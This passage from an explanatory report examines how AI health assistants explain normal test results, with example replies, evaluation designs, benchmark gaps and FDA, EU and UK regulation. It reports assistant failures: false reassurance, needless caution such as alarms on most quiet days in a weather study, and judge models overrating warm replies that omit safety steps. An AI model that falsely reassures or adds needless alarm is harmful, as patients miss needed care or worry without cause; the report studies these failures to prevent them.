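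An assistant can use the wording of this guidance, but it can't take on the doctor's role. NICE expects the professional who ordered a test to act on the result or explicitly hand over responsibility for it. An assistant can't examine the patient, repeat the test or make a referral, so it should send anyone with a continuing symptom back to the professional who ordered the test. It can also list what the doctor might do next. Bradley and colleagues mention repeating the test after an interval, ordering a different scan, asking a specialist for advice and referring the patient.

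There is less evidence that safety-netting works than the guidance might suggest. *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) drew on 95 documents, of which 64 were research articles and only two were randomised trials. More than half of the research articles were qualitative studies, such as interviews, which can show why advice fails but not how often it leads to an earlier diagnosis. Doctors also have no agreed way of safety-netting, according to *Acceptability of text messages for safety netting patients with low-risk cancer symptoms*.

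Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients feared looking like time-wasters if they returned with the same symptom, which is especially relevant after a normal result. Self-care advice could make them more reluctant to return. The researchers recommend explicitly inviting patients to come back, even if nothing has changed. One return visit may not be enough. The article on the action plan cites a study of 3,298 British patients whose cancer was diagnosed as an emergency, 41% of whom had seen a GP at least three times in the preceding weeks and months.

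### Explaining a normal result before the test

People may understand a normal result better if they know in advance what it would mean. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, Petrie, Müller and colleagues (2007) tested this with 92 patients in Auckland with chest pain who were about to take an exercise test of the heart. One group received the standard sheet on what to wear, the procedure and its risks. Another received a 450-word pamphlet that also explained what a normal result would mean, what else might cause chest pain, and what to do if the pain continued. A third group read the pamphlet and briefly discussed it with a psychologist. The analysis left out 15 patients whose tests were positive.

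| One month after a normal test | Standard sheet | Pamphlet | Pamphlet and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured | 35% | 40% | 69% |
| Still had chest pain | 36% | 28% | 17% |
| Taking heart drugs | 25% | 8% | 4% |

The discussion made a clear difference to reassurance, while the pamphlet alone did not. The difference in heart drug use could be due to chance, because each group had only about 25 patients at that point. Petrie and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of principle that needs repeating in a larger sample.

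Patients can also be reassured too much. They scored higher on the reassurance scale if they thought the test was accurate and believed they needed no more tests, so someone who wrongly thought the test was infallible would have scored well. The psychologist also told patients that a normal result would make their risk of coronary artery disease as low as anyone's in the general population, which may be too strong for a patient whose risk was high before the test. The trial shows that an explanation beforehand can reassure people, but not that it leaves them with an accurate idea of their risk.

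A later trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results in rapid access chest pain clinic* (Hicks, Cocks and colleagues, 2014), did not find the same benefit from talking. It gave 120 patients in Manchester a similar pamphlet before their tests, and half also discussed it with a nurse. A month later, the average reassurance score was 34.2 out of 50 with the discussion and 33.7 without it. Every patient received the pamphlet, so the trial can't show whether the pamphlet itself helped. In the interview study *Exploring Patient Experience of Chest Pain Before and After Implementation of an Early Rule-Out Pathway*, patients seemed more reassured if they had heard what their troponin results might mean before having the test.

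Most people probably ask an assistant about a result after it arrives, but some ask before the test. The assistant could then say, "If the X-ray is clear and you're still coughing in three weeks, you'll need to go back." People may accept that advice more easily before a normal result has reassured them, although nobody has tested this.

### A healthy young adult with a normal panel

Suppose a woman of 26 has a routine blood panel for a new job. She tells the assistant that she feels well, and asks whether her results are all right. A weak reply would be:

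> Your results all appear to be within the normal range. However, normal blood tests do not rule out every medical condition, including some serious diseases such as cancer. Results should always be interpreted alongside your full medical history, so I recommend discussing them with your doctor and asking whether you need further testing.

A better one would be:

> All your results are in range. You feel well and this was a routine check, so you don't need to do anything about them or repeat the tests. The panel checked your blood cells, liver, kidneys and thyroid. If you get a new symptom later, it's still worth having it looked at as you normally would, even though these results were fine. You'll also still need your usual screening appointments, because this panel doesn't replace them.

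Every sentence in the weak reply is true, but together they suggest a risk that she has no particular reason to worry about. In the 2026 study by Nicholson and colleagues, only 116 of 47,027 adults under 40 with unexpected weight loss, or about one in 400, were diagnosed with cancer within six months. A 26-year-old woman with no symptoms has a much lower risk than that.

The better reply includes one caution, that she shouldn't use these results to dismiss a future symptom. Doing so is the main way a correct "all normal" could harm her. The reply doesn't mention cancer, give a number, or ask her to do anything now.

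### A smoker with a clear X-ray and a lasting cough

A man of 58 who smokes has been coughing for seven weeks. His GP sent him for a chest X-ray, in line with NICE's advice for people aged 40 and over who have ever smoked and have an unexplained cough. The report says the X-ray is clear, and he asks an assistant whether he can stop worrying. A weak reply would be:

> Good news! Your chest X-ray is clear, with no sign of a tumour, infection or fluid. A lingering cough is very common in smokers and usually comes from irritated airways. Smoking less and drinking plenty of fluids should help. If you have any concerns, consult your doctor.

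A better one would be:

> Your clear X-ray is good news. Lung cancer is now unlikely, but there is still a small chance of it. Out of 1,000 people over 50 who have smoked, had a symptom such as a cough and then had a clear X-ray, about 5 find out within a year that they have lung cancer and about 995 don't. The X-ray doesn't explain your cough, and seven weeks is a long time to have one. Please book a GP appointment for this week or next, even if the cough hasn't changed. You won't be wasting anyone's time. Tell the GP that you smoke, how long you've been coughing and that the X-ray was clear, and ask what the next step is. If you're still coughing three weeks after that appointment, go back. Call the GP the same day if you cough up any blood, even once, and within a few days if you start losing weight without trying or get more breathless. If you are struggling to breathe or have severe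 chest pain, call an ambulance.

The count is an estimate based on the Leeds study by Bradley and colleagues. Of the 114 people diagnosed with lung cancer within a year, 107 had smoked, compared with about two-thirds of everyone in the study. If the X-ray is equally accurate in smokers and non-smokers, about 26 of the 28 missed cancers were in people who had smoked. That group had roughly 5,300 negative X-rays, so the X-ray missed a cancer in about 5 of every 1,000, compared with 3 to 4 in 1,000 for everyone with a negative X-ray. The figure combines current and former smokers of all ages over 50, so a heavy smoker in his seventies would have a higher risk.

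The better reply doesn't mention that the X-ray missed a quarter of the cancers in Leeds, because the man might think he had a one in four chance of cancer. It also drops the suggestion that smoking explains the cough, which would be a guess and would give him a reason not to go back. Petrie and Sherriff argue that a less serious explanation for a symptom reassures patients better than hearing that nothing is wrong, but that may be good advice only for a doctor who has finished investigating.

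The reply doesn't tell him to insist on a CT scan. *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals* found that about 1.4% of people British GPs sent for a chest X-ray had lung cancer. It concludes that doctors don't yet know which patients with a normal X-ray should have a CT scan, and that hospitals probably couldn't scan everyone with symptoms. Once the man has made the appointment, his GP can judge better than the assistant whether he needs a scan.

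### A normal panel and unexplained weight loss

The 61-year-old man with the normal blood panel originally told the assistant nothing about his weight. Suppose that this time the assistant asks why he had the test. He answers that he has been tired for two months and has gone from 76 to 72 kilos without trying. A weak reply would be:

> All your results are within their reference ranges. You have no sign of anaemia, and your liver, kidney and thyroid results are normal. Tiredness and mild weight loss are often linked to stress, poor sleep or changes in diet. If you have concerns, it's best to consult a healthcare professional.

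A better one would be:

> Your results are all in range. You aren't anaemic, and thyroid or kidney trouble is unlikely. But the results don't explain why you're losing weight, and they can't rule out cancer. You've lost more than 5% of your weight without trying, and at your age a doctor should look into that quickly, even when blood tests are normal. Most people in your position don't have cancer, but the chance is high enough to check now. I'd keep your next appointment, and if it's more than a week away, I'd ring the surgery today and ask for an earlier one. You could say, "I'm 61, I've lost four kilos in two months without trying, and my blood tests were normal. Do I need more tests or a referral?" Your GP may suggest a stool test, a chest X-ray or a scan. Until then, it would help to weigh yourself once a week and write it down. Trouble swallowing, blood in your stool or urine, coughing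 up blood, or yellowing skin are all reasons to call the surgery the same day.

The assistant in the weak reply had the crucial fact but explained it away. In the better reply, the assistant explains what the panel established and keeps that separate from the weight loss.

The advice to act quickly follows NICE's recommendation for people aged 60 and over, which does not depend on an abnormal blood test. NICE also recommends a FIT for people aged 50 and over with unexplained weight loss, and an urgent chest X-ray for people aged 40 and over with two symptoms from a list that includes tiredness and weight loss. He qualifies for both, and his panel included neither test. An assistant in another country would need to follow local guidance.

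This reply gives no count of people because no sound figure exists for a man with this combination of results. In the 2026 study by Nicholson and colleagues, 6.5% of people in their sixties with unexpected weight loss were diagnosed with cancer within six months. In *Prioritising primary care patients with unexpected weight loss for cancer investigation* (2024), Nicholson, Virdee and colleagues used the records of 326,240 adults to measure how much single blood tests change that risk. A normal haemoglobin had a negative likelihood ratio of 0.66, which would lower the risk from 6.5% to 4.4%. A normal C-reactive protein, the most informative single test, had a ratio of 0.48, which would still leave a risk of 3.2%. Normal creatinine (0.92) and liver enzymes (0.97) hardly change the risk.

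Several normal results together may lower the risk of cancer further, but their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied, because a cancer that leaves one value normal may leave the others normal too. In *Combining simple blood tests to identify primary care patients with unexpected weight loss*, Nicholson, Aveyard and colleagues (2021) developed risk scores to find out whether combinations of tests could spare some patients further investigation. Unless a doctor applies such a score to the man's case, his normal panel isn't a good enough reason to stop looking for cancer.

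The advice on the same panel would differ at another age. Among people in their forties with unexpected weight loss, about 1% had cancer within six months, and NICE relies on safety-netting for adults under 60. A 45-year-old with no other symptoms could reasonably agree a review date with the GP and keep a record of his weight. In the 2024 study, men's risk was above 3% from the age of 50, but NICE's recommendation on weight loss alone starts at 60. An assistant should still tell a man of 55 to see his GP soon, and could suggest asking about a FIT.

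### The costs of too much caution

If an assistant treated every normal result like the weight-loss case, it would send many healthy people to the doctor, as ChatGPT Health did with most of the mild cases in its test.

Extra tests can create problems, because healthy people's results sometimes fall outside the reference interval. If the 26-year-old repeated her blood tests with a panel of 20 independent items, she would have a 64% chance of at least one abnormal value even if she were healthy. She might then need further tests to show that nothing was wrong.

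Vague caution can also cause worry. *Reassuring patients about normal test results*, an editorial published alongside the Auckland trial, suggests that uncertainty about what a normal result means, or how accurate it is, may make symptoms worse and lead to unnecessary visits. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* reports that some patients felt anxious or confused about normal results, especially when nobody had interpreted them. In one survey it covers, people who were unsure whether they needed follow-up were more likely to be anxious. A plain "you don't need to do anything" may therefore help a healthy person more than a list of possible exceptions.

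People may also stop reading warnings that appear under every answer, though no published study appears to have tested this with AI explanations of test results. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend that doctors consider safety-netting whenever a diagnosis is uncertain or may change, even if the risk seems low. This could lead to very frequent warnings, but an assistant can follow the recommendation without warning the 26-year-old about cancer, because she has no symptom to diagnose.

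Specific advice doesn't have to increase visits. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety in Primary Care* notes that safety-netting may safely reduce unnecessary return visits. Someone who knows that a cough often takes three weeks to clear has less reason to book an appointment after five days.

### Why "consult your doctor" is a poor substitute

All three weak replies end with some version of "consult your doctor". If the same line appears whether the remaining risk is one in 10,000 or one in 20, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it can't help the reader tell which risk they face.

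It also doesn't tell the man with the weight loss why he should go, how soon, or what to say when he gets there, all of which would make the advice easier to follow. According to *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult appropriately*, safety-netting doesn't work if the advice is not specific enough, or if the patient doesn't hear or understand it. "If you have any concerns" is especially weak after a normal result, because the people who most need the advice are those who have been falsely reassured, and they have no concerns.

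When the assistant knows nothing about the person, a conditional sentence works better than the generic line: "If you had this test because of a symptom and you still have it, book an appointment within two weeks." The generic line also offers some protection, and it is easy to include and rarely wrong. The two weeks here and the three weeks in the example replies are reasonable choices, not figures from a trial. Guidance recommends that doctors give a time frame but rarely specifies how long it should be, since that depends on the symptom.

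### When a clinician is hard to reach

Some people turn to AI because they can't reach or afford a doctor. For them, "see your GP this week" may be correct advice that they can't follow. An assistant should not lower its estimate of the risk because care is hard to get. It can ask what is stopping the person from seeing a doctor and suggest a step they can reach and afford that would still deal with the risk.

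For the man with the weight loss, that could be a phone call or a patient portal message, which the assistant can help him write. In the United States, the assistant could point him to a community health centre that charges according to income. If he can afford only one visit, the assistant should tell him plainly that this is the one to pay for, and that repeating the same blood panel privately would be a poor use of the money.

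Some people have no choice but to wait. They need a shorter list of danger signs, somewhere to go if one appears, and a date to try again even if nothing has changed. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that booking follow-up in advance helped patients who were reluctant to bother the doctor during the pandemic. An assistant could offer a reminder for the same purpose, as long as the person understands that no clinician is monitoring them in the meantime.

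A small remaining risk may justify a free phone call but not a day's lost wages. The person can make that choice only if the assistant states the risk and the recommended follow-up separately from what the person can afford.

### When numbers or long texts are hard to follow

People with weaker numeracy were more likely to misunderstand a negative Covid result, so the most important part of the message should be clear without numbers. The reply to the smoker would still make sense without its count: cancer is unlikely but possible, the cough needs an appointment, and blood means a call the same day. If the assistant gives a count, it should count whole people and use the same total throughout, since "5 in 1,000" and "1 in 200" can look like different risks.

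Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that pictures, recordings and colour coding helped people who had difficulty with written information. But a page of 30 green values may suggest good health so strongly that the text below can't correct the impression, so it would be safer to use colour to show what the person should do. The review also suggests giving information in small pieces, with the most important first. For anyone with a continuing symptom, that means putting the appointment before the explanation of each blood value. A plain-language explanation can still include useful technical terms, which patients in the studies also wanted.

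Checking that the person has understood is probably more useful than simplifying the text further. The review recommends that doctors consider doing this, particularly when they aren't seeing the patient in person. An assistant could ask, "What will you do if you're still coughing in three weeks?" If the man answers that he'll stop worrying because the X-ray was clear, the assistant can correct him before he closes the app.

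## How can an assistant be tested for false reassurance, and what do regulators require?

An explanation of a normal result can fail in what the assistant says, what the reader understands or what the reader then does. Each needs its own test, because a reply that doctors would approve can still leave someone certain that they are well, and someone who understands the risk can still miss a follow-up appointment. Each test is slower and more expensive than the one before, so a developer has good reason to fix problems in the replies before recruiting patients.

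### What the assistant says

The simplest test uses pairs of messages that are identical except that one includes normal test results. For example, the 61-year-old man describes his tiredness and weight loss in both messages, but only the second says that his kidney and thyroid results were normal. Those results barely change his risk of cancer, so the advice should be equally urgent in both replies. If the assistant tells him to see a doctor this week in the first reply but to keep an eye on his weight in the second, the normal results have wrongly made its advice less urgent, and the second reply will probably give him false reassurance.

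*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used pairs that were close to this design, but it added normal and abnormal findings together, so the effect of a single normal result is unknown. The messages should sound like a patient wrote them and allow an open-ended answer, because the later comparison of six models showed that the format can change the results.

An assistant could do well on a test that used only such pairs by ignoring every normal result. Some pairs should therefore include a normal result that lowers the risk enough to make the advice less urgent, such as a normal FIT in someone with mild bowel symptoms. Other cases should describe healthy people with normal routine panels, like the 26-year-old woman with the new job, to check whether the assistant raises needless alarm by sending them for more tests.

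In another version, the scripted patient should paste in only his blood panel and reveal his weight loss only if the assistant asks. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a simpler test, which deletes the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good reply acknowledges the gap, expresses uncertainty or asks a question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) names false reassurance as an error that can happen before anyone has established what the problem is. It proposes checking whether the model asks key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan, such as cancelling an appointment.

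Scoring is harder than writing the cases, because falsely reassuring replies rarely contain a false sentence. Replies to the man with the weight loss could receive these labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit false reassurance | "These results rule out anything serious." |
| Implied false reassurance | "Everything is in range, and stress often causes weight loss." |
| Caution too vague to act on | "All normal. If you have any concerns, consult your doctor." |
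| Safe | "These results don't explain your weight loss. See your GP this week." |
| Needless alarm | "This could be advanced cancer. Go to the emergency department now." |

To identify implied reassurance consistently, two clinicians could each judge whether a doctor would see the man soon enough if he did only what the reply advised. If not, the reply fails, however many true statements it contains. The clinicians shouldn't know which model wrote the reply, and they should be able to give it two labels, since a reply can mention the limits of blood tests and still imply that he is fine.

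Developers often use another AI model to score replies because it is much cheaper than paying clinicians. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 difficult medical scenarios, with GPT-5 as the first judge. People then reviewed 760 of the replies and found that the automated scoring tended to overrate those whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. A warm reply to a normal result could easily be overrated in the same way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* adds that how safe a model looks can depend on whether the judge is a person or a model from the same company.

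An average score can also hide dangerous failures. In the tests by Feier and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI system that advised clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics. Its guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of patient visits involved a harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, although follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

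A test for false reassurance should include many cases and report the failure rate for each type. If an assistant passes all 16 cases in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 different cases without a failure. Repeating one case 300 times would not rule it out, although a few repeats are useful because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

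### A worked example from severe weather

Fadurudeen's November 2026 study of severe-weather advice is a useful template because it measured both false reassurance and false alarms in the same assistant. It used 117 cases built from real weather records: 69 with an official US alert in force, 32 with no alert, and 16 in places outside the US that the alert service doesn't cover. A Claude model answered each case under several conditions.

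| What the model had | False reassurance during an alert | Alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Live alerts and the product's full instructions | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% |
| Live alerts and minimal instructions | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% |
| No alerts and minimal instructions | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% |
| No alerts and an instruction to disclose this | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% |

Every case of false reassurance was implicit, so a test that looked only for explicit denials of an alert would have found nothing.

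The last column shows why controls matter. The model never gave false reassurance when there were live alerts, but under minimal instructions it raised some alarm on 87.5% of quiet days. Most of these alarms were minor, and only 3.1% of the quiet-day replies rated the danger as moderate or worse. The overall alarm rate fell to 31.3% after one added sentence told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. An assistant that explains blood tests may likewise need explicit instructions for a healthy person with a normal result.

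Telling the model to disclose that it couldn't see alerts made no clear difference to false reassurance. Twelve of the 69 replies disclosed this limitation, while 31 still described calm conditions or no threat.

Fadurudeen also tried scoring the replies with a program that searched for key phrases. It found only four of the 57 cases of false reassurance, and its scores wrongly suggested that the disclosure instruction had worked. An early pilot with 16 cases was also misleading because it found no false reassurance with that instruction.

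Like the weather study, a health test can keep its cases fixed, change one thing at a time, include quiet days and have people read the replies. The study's percentages don't apply to health, because they come from one model and one week of October weather, and the only person who labelled the replies had built the product. He also wrote the final categories after seeing some results, and those categories changed the full product's rate from 9.1% to 0%. A health test should fix its scoring rule in advance and use at least two raters.

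Health also has no equivalent of the official alert to score replies against, so clinicians have to agree on the right advice without knowing what is wrong with the patient. The scoring would also need to count replies that mention the danger but play it down. Fadurudeen did not count these, but in health they may be the most common form of false reassurance.

### What current health benchmarks score

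No widely used health benchmark for AI appears to score false reassurance after a normal result as a separate error, and most contain few questions that could test for it. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted about 18,700 queries from six collections by what the user wanted. In the main set of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, only 52 queries (1.4%) asked for an interpretation of a test. MedRedQA, which draws on questions posted to doctors on Reddit, had 593 (11.7%). The analysis doesn't show how many of these queries involved normal results.

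Several benchmarks measure something close to false reassurance:

- *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models tell patients what care they need and how soon, and treats unnecessary urgent advice as a problem as well as missed emergencies. A normal result that makes the advice less urgent would show up only if the benchmark included paired cases.
- *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a reply leaves out, on a scale from 0 to 4. This suits false reassurance better than a count of false statements, but its scenarios are mostly about other omissions.
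- *PatientAgentBench* (2026) marks down "formulaic reassurance", such as telling patients that they are "not alone in this journey". That is a fault of tone. A plain and friendly "your results are fine" could score well.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) sets out a broader list of things to measure, including delayed care as a possible harm and "risk disclosure", meaning whether a reply contains adequate warnings. An evaluator could use these measures to catch false reassurance, but could also give full marks for disclosure to a reply whose only warning is a standard line about consulting a doctor. Sivanathan and colleagues make the related criticism that benchmarks usually count all errors equally. If a model loses one point for either missing a cancer or recommending an unnecessary appointment, it can raise its score by becoming more reassuring.

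Researchers could add the missing test for false reassurance to existing benchmarks with fairly little work. They could take cases with agreed advice, add a normal result that shouldn't change that advice, and report how often the assistant's advice becomes less urgent.

### What the reader understands

The second level of testing shows replies to people and asks what they now believe. The lateral flow experiment is a good starting point, but its correct answer repeated the wording of the message. A better test would ask questions that readers can't answer by matching phrases:

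- Out of 1,000 people in this situation, how many do you think have the disease?
- What would you do next, and by when?
- What would make you change that plan?

Each reader should see one of two cases with very different remaining risks, such as 0.5% and 18%. If the two groups give similar answers, they have learned from the explanation that medical tests are imperfect, but not how much risk is left. The study should count people who are too worried as well as those who think they are safe, and it should include enough people with weak numeracy to report their results separately.

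Some participants should talk to the assistant instead of reading a prewritten reply, since users in the British chatbot study often left out important facts. The researchers should also ask the questions again a week later, because the man with the blood panel has to remember the advice until his appointment.

### What the reader does

Only a trial with real patients can show whether a better explanation leads more people to get the follow-up they need. The trial could recruit adults whose normal results have just appeared in a patient portal and randomly assign them to one of two explanations. One would describe each value and give general advice to consult a doctor, as assistants commonly do now. The other would follow the five steps described earlier, including a specific next step and date.

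Before anyone reads an explanation, two clinicians would use the medical record to decide whether each person needs follow-up and how soon. They would not know which explanation each person would get. Asking patients about their symptoms would give the clinicians better information, but it might remind people in both groups to see a doctor and hide the effect of the explanation. The doctor's stated reason for ordering the test is a safer source.

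The trial needs two main outcomes. The first is how many people who need follow-up complete it within six weeks. The second is how many visits about the result the clinicians judge unnecessary among people who don't need follow-up. An explanation that improved the first outcome by frightening everyone would worsen the second. Appointment records should supply both, since people may misremember why they stayed at home.

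The number of people needed depends on how large a difference the trial has to detect. If a share *a* completes follow-up in one group and *b* in the other, the usual formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false finding if there is none. For needless visits, the aim is to show that the new explanation doesn't raise them by more than five percentage points, so the calculation uses five points instead of the difference. The rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

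| Outcome | Assumed rates | People per group | Allowing for 10% dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed follow-up, large effect | 60% and 70% | 354 | 394 |
| Needed follow-up, small effect | 60% and 65% | 1,468 | 1,632 |
| Needless visits, no more than 5 points higher | 10% in both | 566 | 629 |

A trial that looked for the large effect would need 788 people who should have follow-up and 1,258 who don't need it, or 2,046 in total. If one in ten people with a normal result needs follow-up, the researchers would have to screen nearly 8,000 people to find the 788.

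Measuring cancer outcomes directly would take a far larger trial. To test whether a better explanation cut the share of cancers found at a late stage from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 770 people with cancer. If five in 1,000 participants had a missed cancer, the rate among smokers with clear X-rays in Leeds, the trial would need about 154,000 people. Completed follow-up is a reasonable substitute for cancer outcomes, as long as the clinicians have chosen follow-up that is worth having.

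Both explanations must be accurate, because giving patients a reply that the researchers believe is dangerous would be unethical. Six weeks in, after the researchers have recorded the main outcome, a nurse should call anyone who needed follow-up and hasn't had it. Calling then protects patients without affecting that outcome. The company would have to keep the same model version throughout, and the researchers should ask participants whether they also consulted another chatbot.

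### What regulators ask of consumer genetic tests

American regulators already require makers of home genetic health tests to show that people can understand the results on their own. One maker, 23andMe, sells tests that use a saliva sample. In November 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company to stop marketing its health reports until it had authorisation. One of the agency's concerns was the test for BRCA gene variants that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false positive could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false negative could leave her unaware of a real risk.

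The FDA authorised some of the company's other health reports in April 2017. Its *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) sets out the conditions. The report must tell users that not having a tested variant "does not rule out" other variants related to the disease. Where the data exist, the company must also calculate the user's risk after the test from the risk before it and the likelihood ratio, using the same odds formula as for a normal blood test.

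The company must then test whether people understand the reports. The participants must vary in age and education, have no training and no experience of the product, and answer within a limited time. The questions cover the purpose of the test, its results, its limitations, other factors that affect the result, and what to do next. At least 90% of answers on each topic must be correct, although the FDA may accept a different standard for some topics. According to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists, people in 23andMe's study understood more than 90% of the information.

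This is a demanding standard. Of the four messages in the lateral flow experiment, only the one with the infographic would have passed, at 91%. But unlike people who paste a blood panel into a chatbot, participants in the genetic test studies get a short lesson on genetic risk before they see a report, which probably raises their scores.

The FDA later authorised a 23andMe test for three BRCA variants, and the agency's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) added the conditions of that authorisation to the federal code. More than 1,000 variants in these genes are known to raise the risk of cancer, so a woman with none of the three could still have another. Before she chooses to see her result, the company must explain what "no variants detected" would mean. It must also warn her that the test doesn't replace recommended screening. The 90% standard also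 applies here.

These rules do not cover every consumer test. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* explains that the agency generally doesn't review low-risk wellness tests, and that a company whose first genetic risk test has clearance can usually add others without a new review. Where the rules apply, a company has to show that customers understand their results, but not that customers with a negative result keep going to their screening appointments.

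### Whether an assistant counts as a medical device

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some kinds of software, including software that displays test results and general background information about a test, but not software intended to interpret the results. An app that explains what creatinine is can therefore stay outside the medical device rules more easily than one that tells a user what their own creatinine level means.

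The other exclusion covers software that supports medical decisions. It applies only if the user is a health professional who can check the basis for each recommendation, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). One of their examples, software that helps a patient with diabetes calculate an insulin dose, counts as a device partly because its user is a patient. An assistant that interprets results for patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion either.

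That doesn't automatically make the assistant a device, because the maker must still intend it for a medical purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Despite such a statement, the FDA can consider advertising and other evidence of a product's intended use, so it is arguable whether a health assistant that invites people to upload their blood tests is a device. A general chatbot that receives blood tests without asking for them is even less likely to count as one.

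Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for doctors' software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance leaves the status of assistants for patients unsettled. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the guidance does not address tools for consumers and patients. Tanna, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, points out that a 2019 version covered them, and expects that any update to the agency's separate policy on medical apps would affect them more than this guidance does.

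In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to judge the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper suggests ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that functions for patients might need stronger controls, because patients are less able than professionals to spot an error. Testing would start with benchmarks and go on to clinical evidence. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), this evidence could range from a review of past cases to a study of new patients.

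FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changed no rules. It describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the paper poses 26 questions, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it drew hundreds of comments. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools spread.

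In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it to do. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to help diagnose, monitor or predict disease in individual people, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. Software that only stores or passes on results is not a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent body's approval before sale. If the software works mainly on laboratory results, the parallel regulation for laboratory tests may apply instead.

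Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use a similar test of intended purpose. The regulator, the MHRA, lists "interpret" among the words in an app's description that suggest it is a medical device. In 2023 the MHRA wrote that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to qualify as a device if its developer made no medical claims, while one adapted for a medical purpose probably would. Two assistants could therefore give a patient the same explanation of an X-ray, and only one would have to meet the device rules.

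### Should assistants have to pass a comprehension test?

The argument for extending the genetic test rule to assistants is that the risk is much the same, since in both cases someone reading a normal result alone may conclude that they are safe. The FDA decided that 23andMe had to give accurate warnings and also show that readers understood its reports. The research on smear and Covid results supports that decision, because many readers misunderstood accurate wording. A comprehension test also costs little compared with a clinical trial. Showing 12 common cases to 100 readers each would take 1,200 people, as many as in the lateral flow experiment.

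The main difficulty is that a genetic report is a fixed text, while an assistant writes a new reply each time. A company could change the model after passing the test. Even without an update, a user who phrased the question differently might get a much worse answer. Regulators could require a sample of replies and a new test after each major update, but they would still be testing only a small part of what the assistant says. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked whether monitoring after launch could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand. For false reassurance, that would work only if companies found out which users missed follow-up, and satisfied users won't report that they missed it.

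Understanding may not change behaviour either. In the Australian study of home Covid tests, most people remembered the accuracy figures but didn't seem to apply them to their own risk. A pass mark could also encourage companies to add warnings until nearly every reader mentions some risk. That would alarm healthy people, so any rule would also have to limit needless alarm.

Making explanations harder to offer also has a downside. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business federation, warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also wants software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework. If only health-specific assistants had to pass tests for false reassurance, some companies might stop explaining results, and their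 users might turn to untested general chatbots.

These objections are stronger against licensing every chatbot than against a narrower requirement. Regulators could begin with products that invite people to upload their results, and test those products on a short list of situations where a normal result often misleads, such as a clear chest X-ray with a lasting cough. The companies could publish the share of readers who understood that they still needed care, and the share of healthy readers who wrongly thought they needed it. Publishing those figures would not require the FDA to decide that an assistant is a medical device, and developers could start voluntarily.
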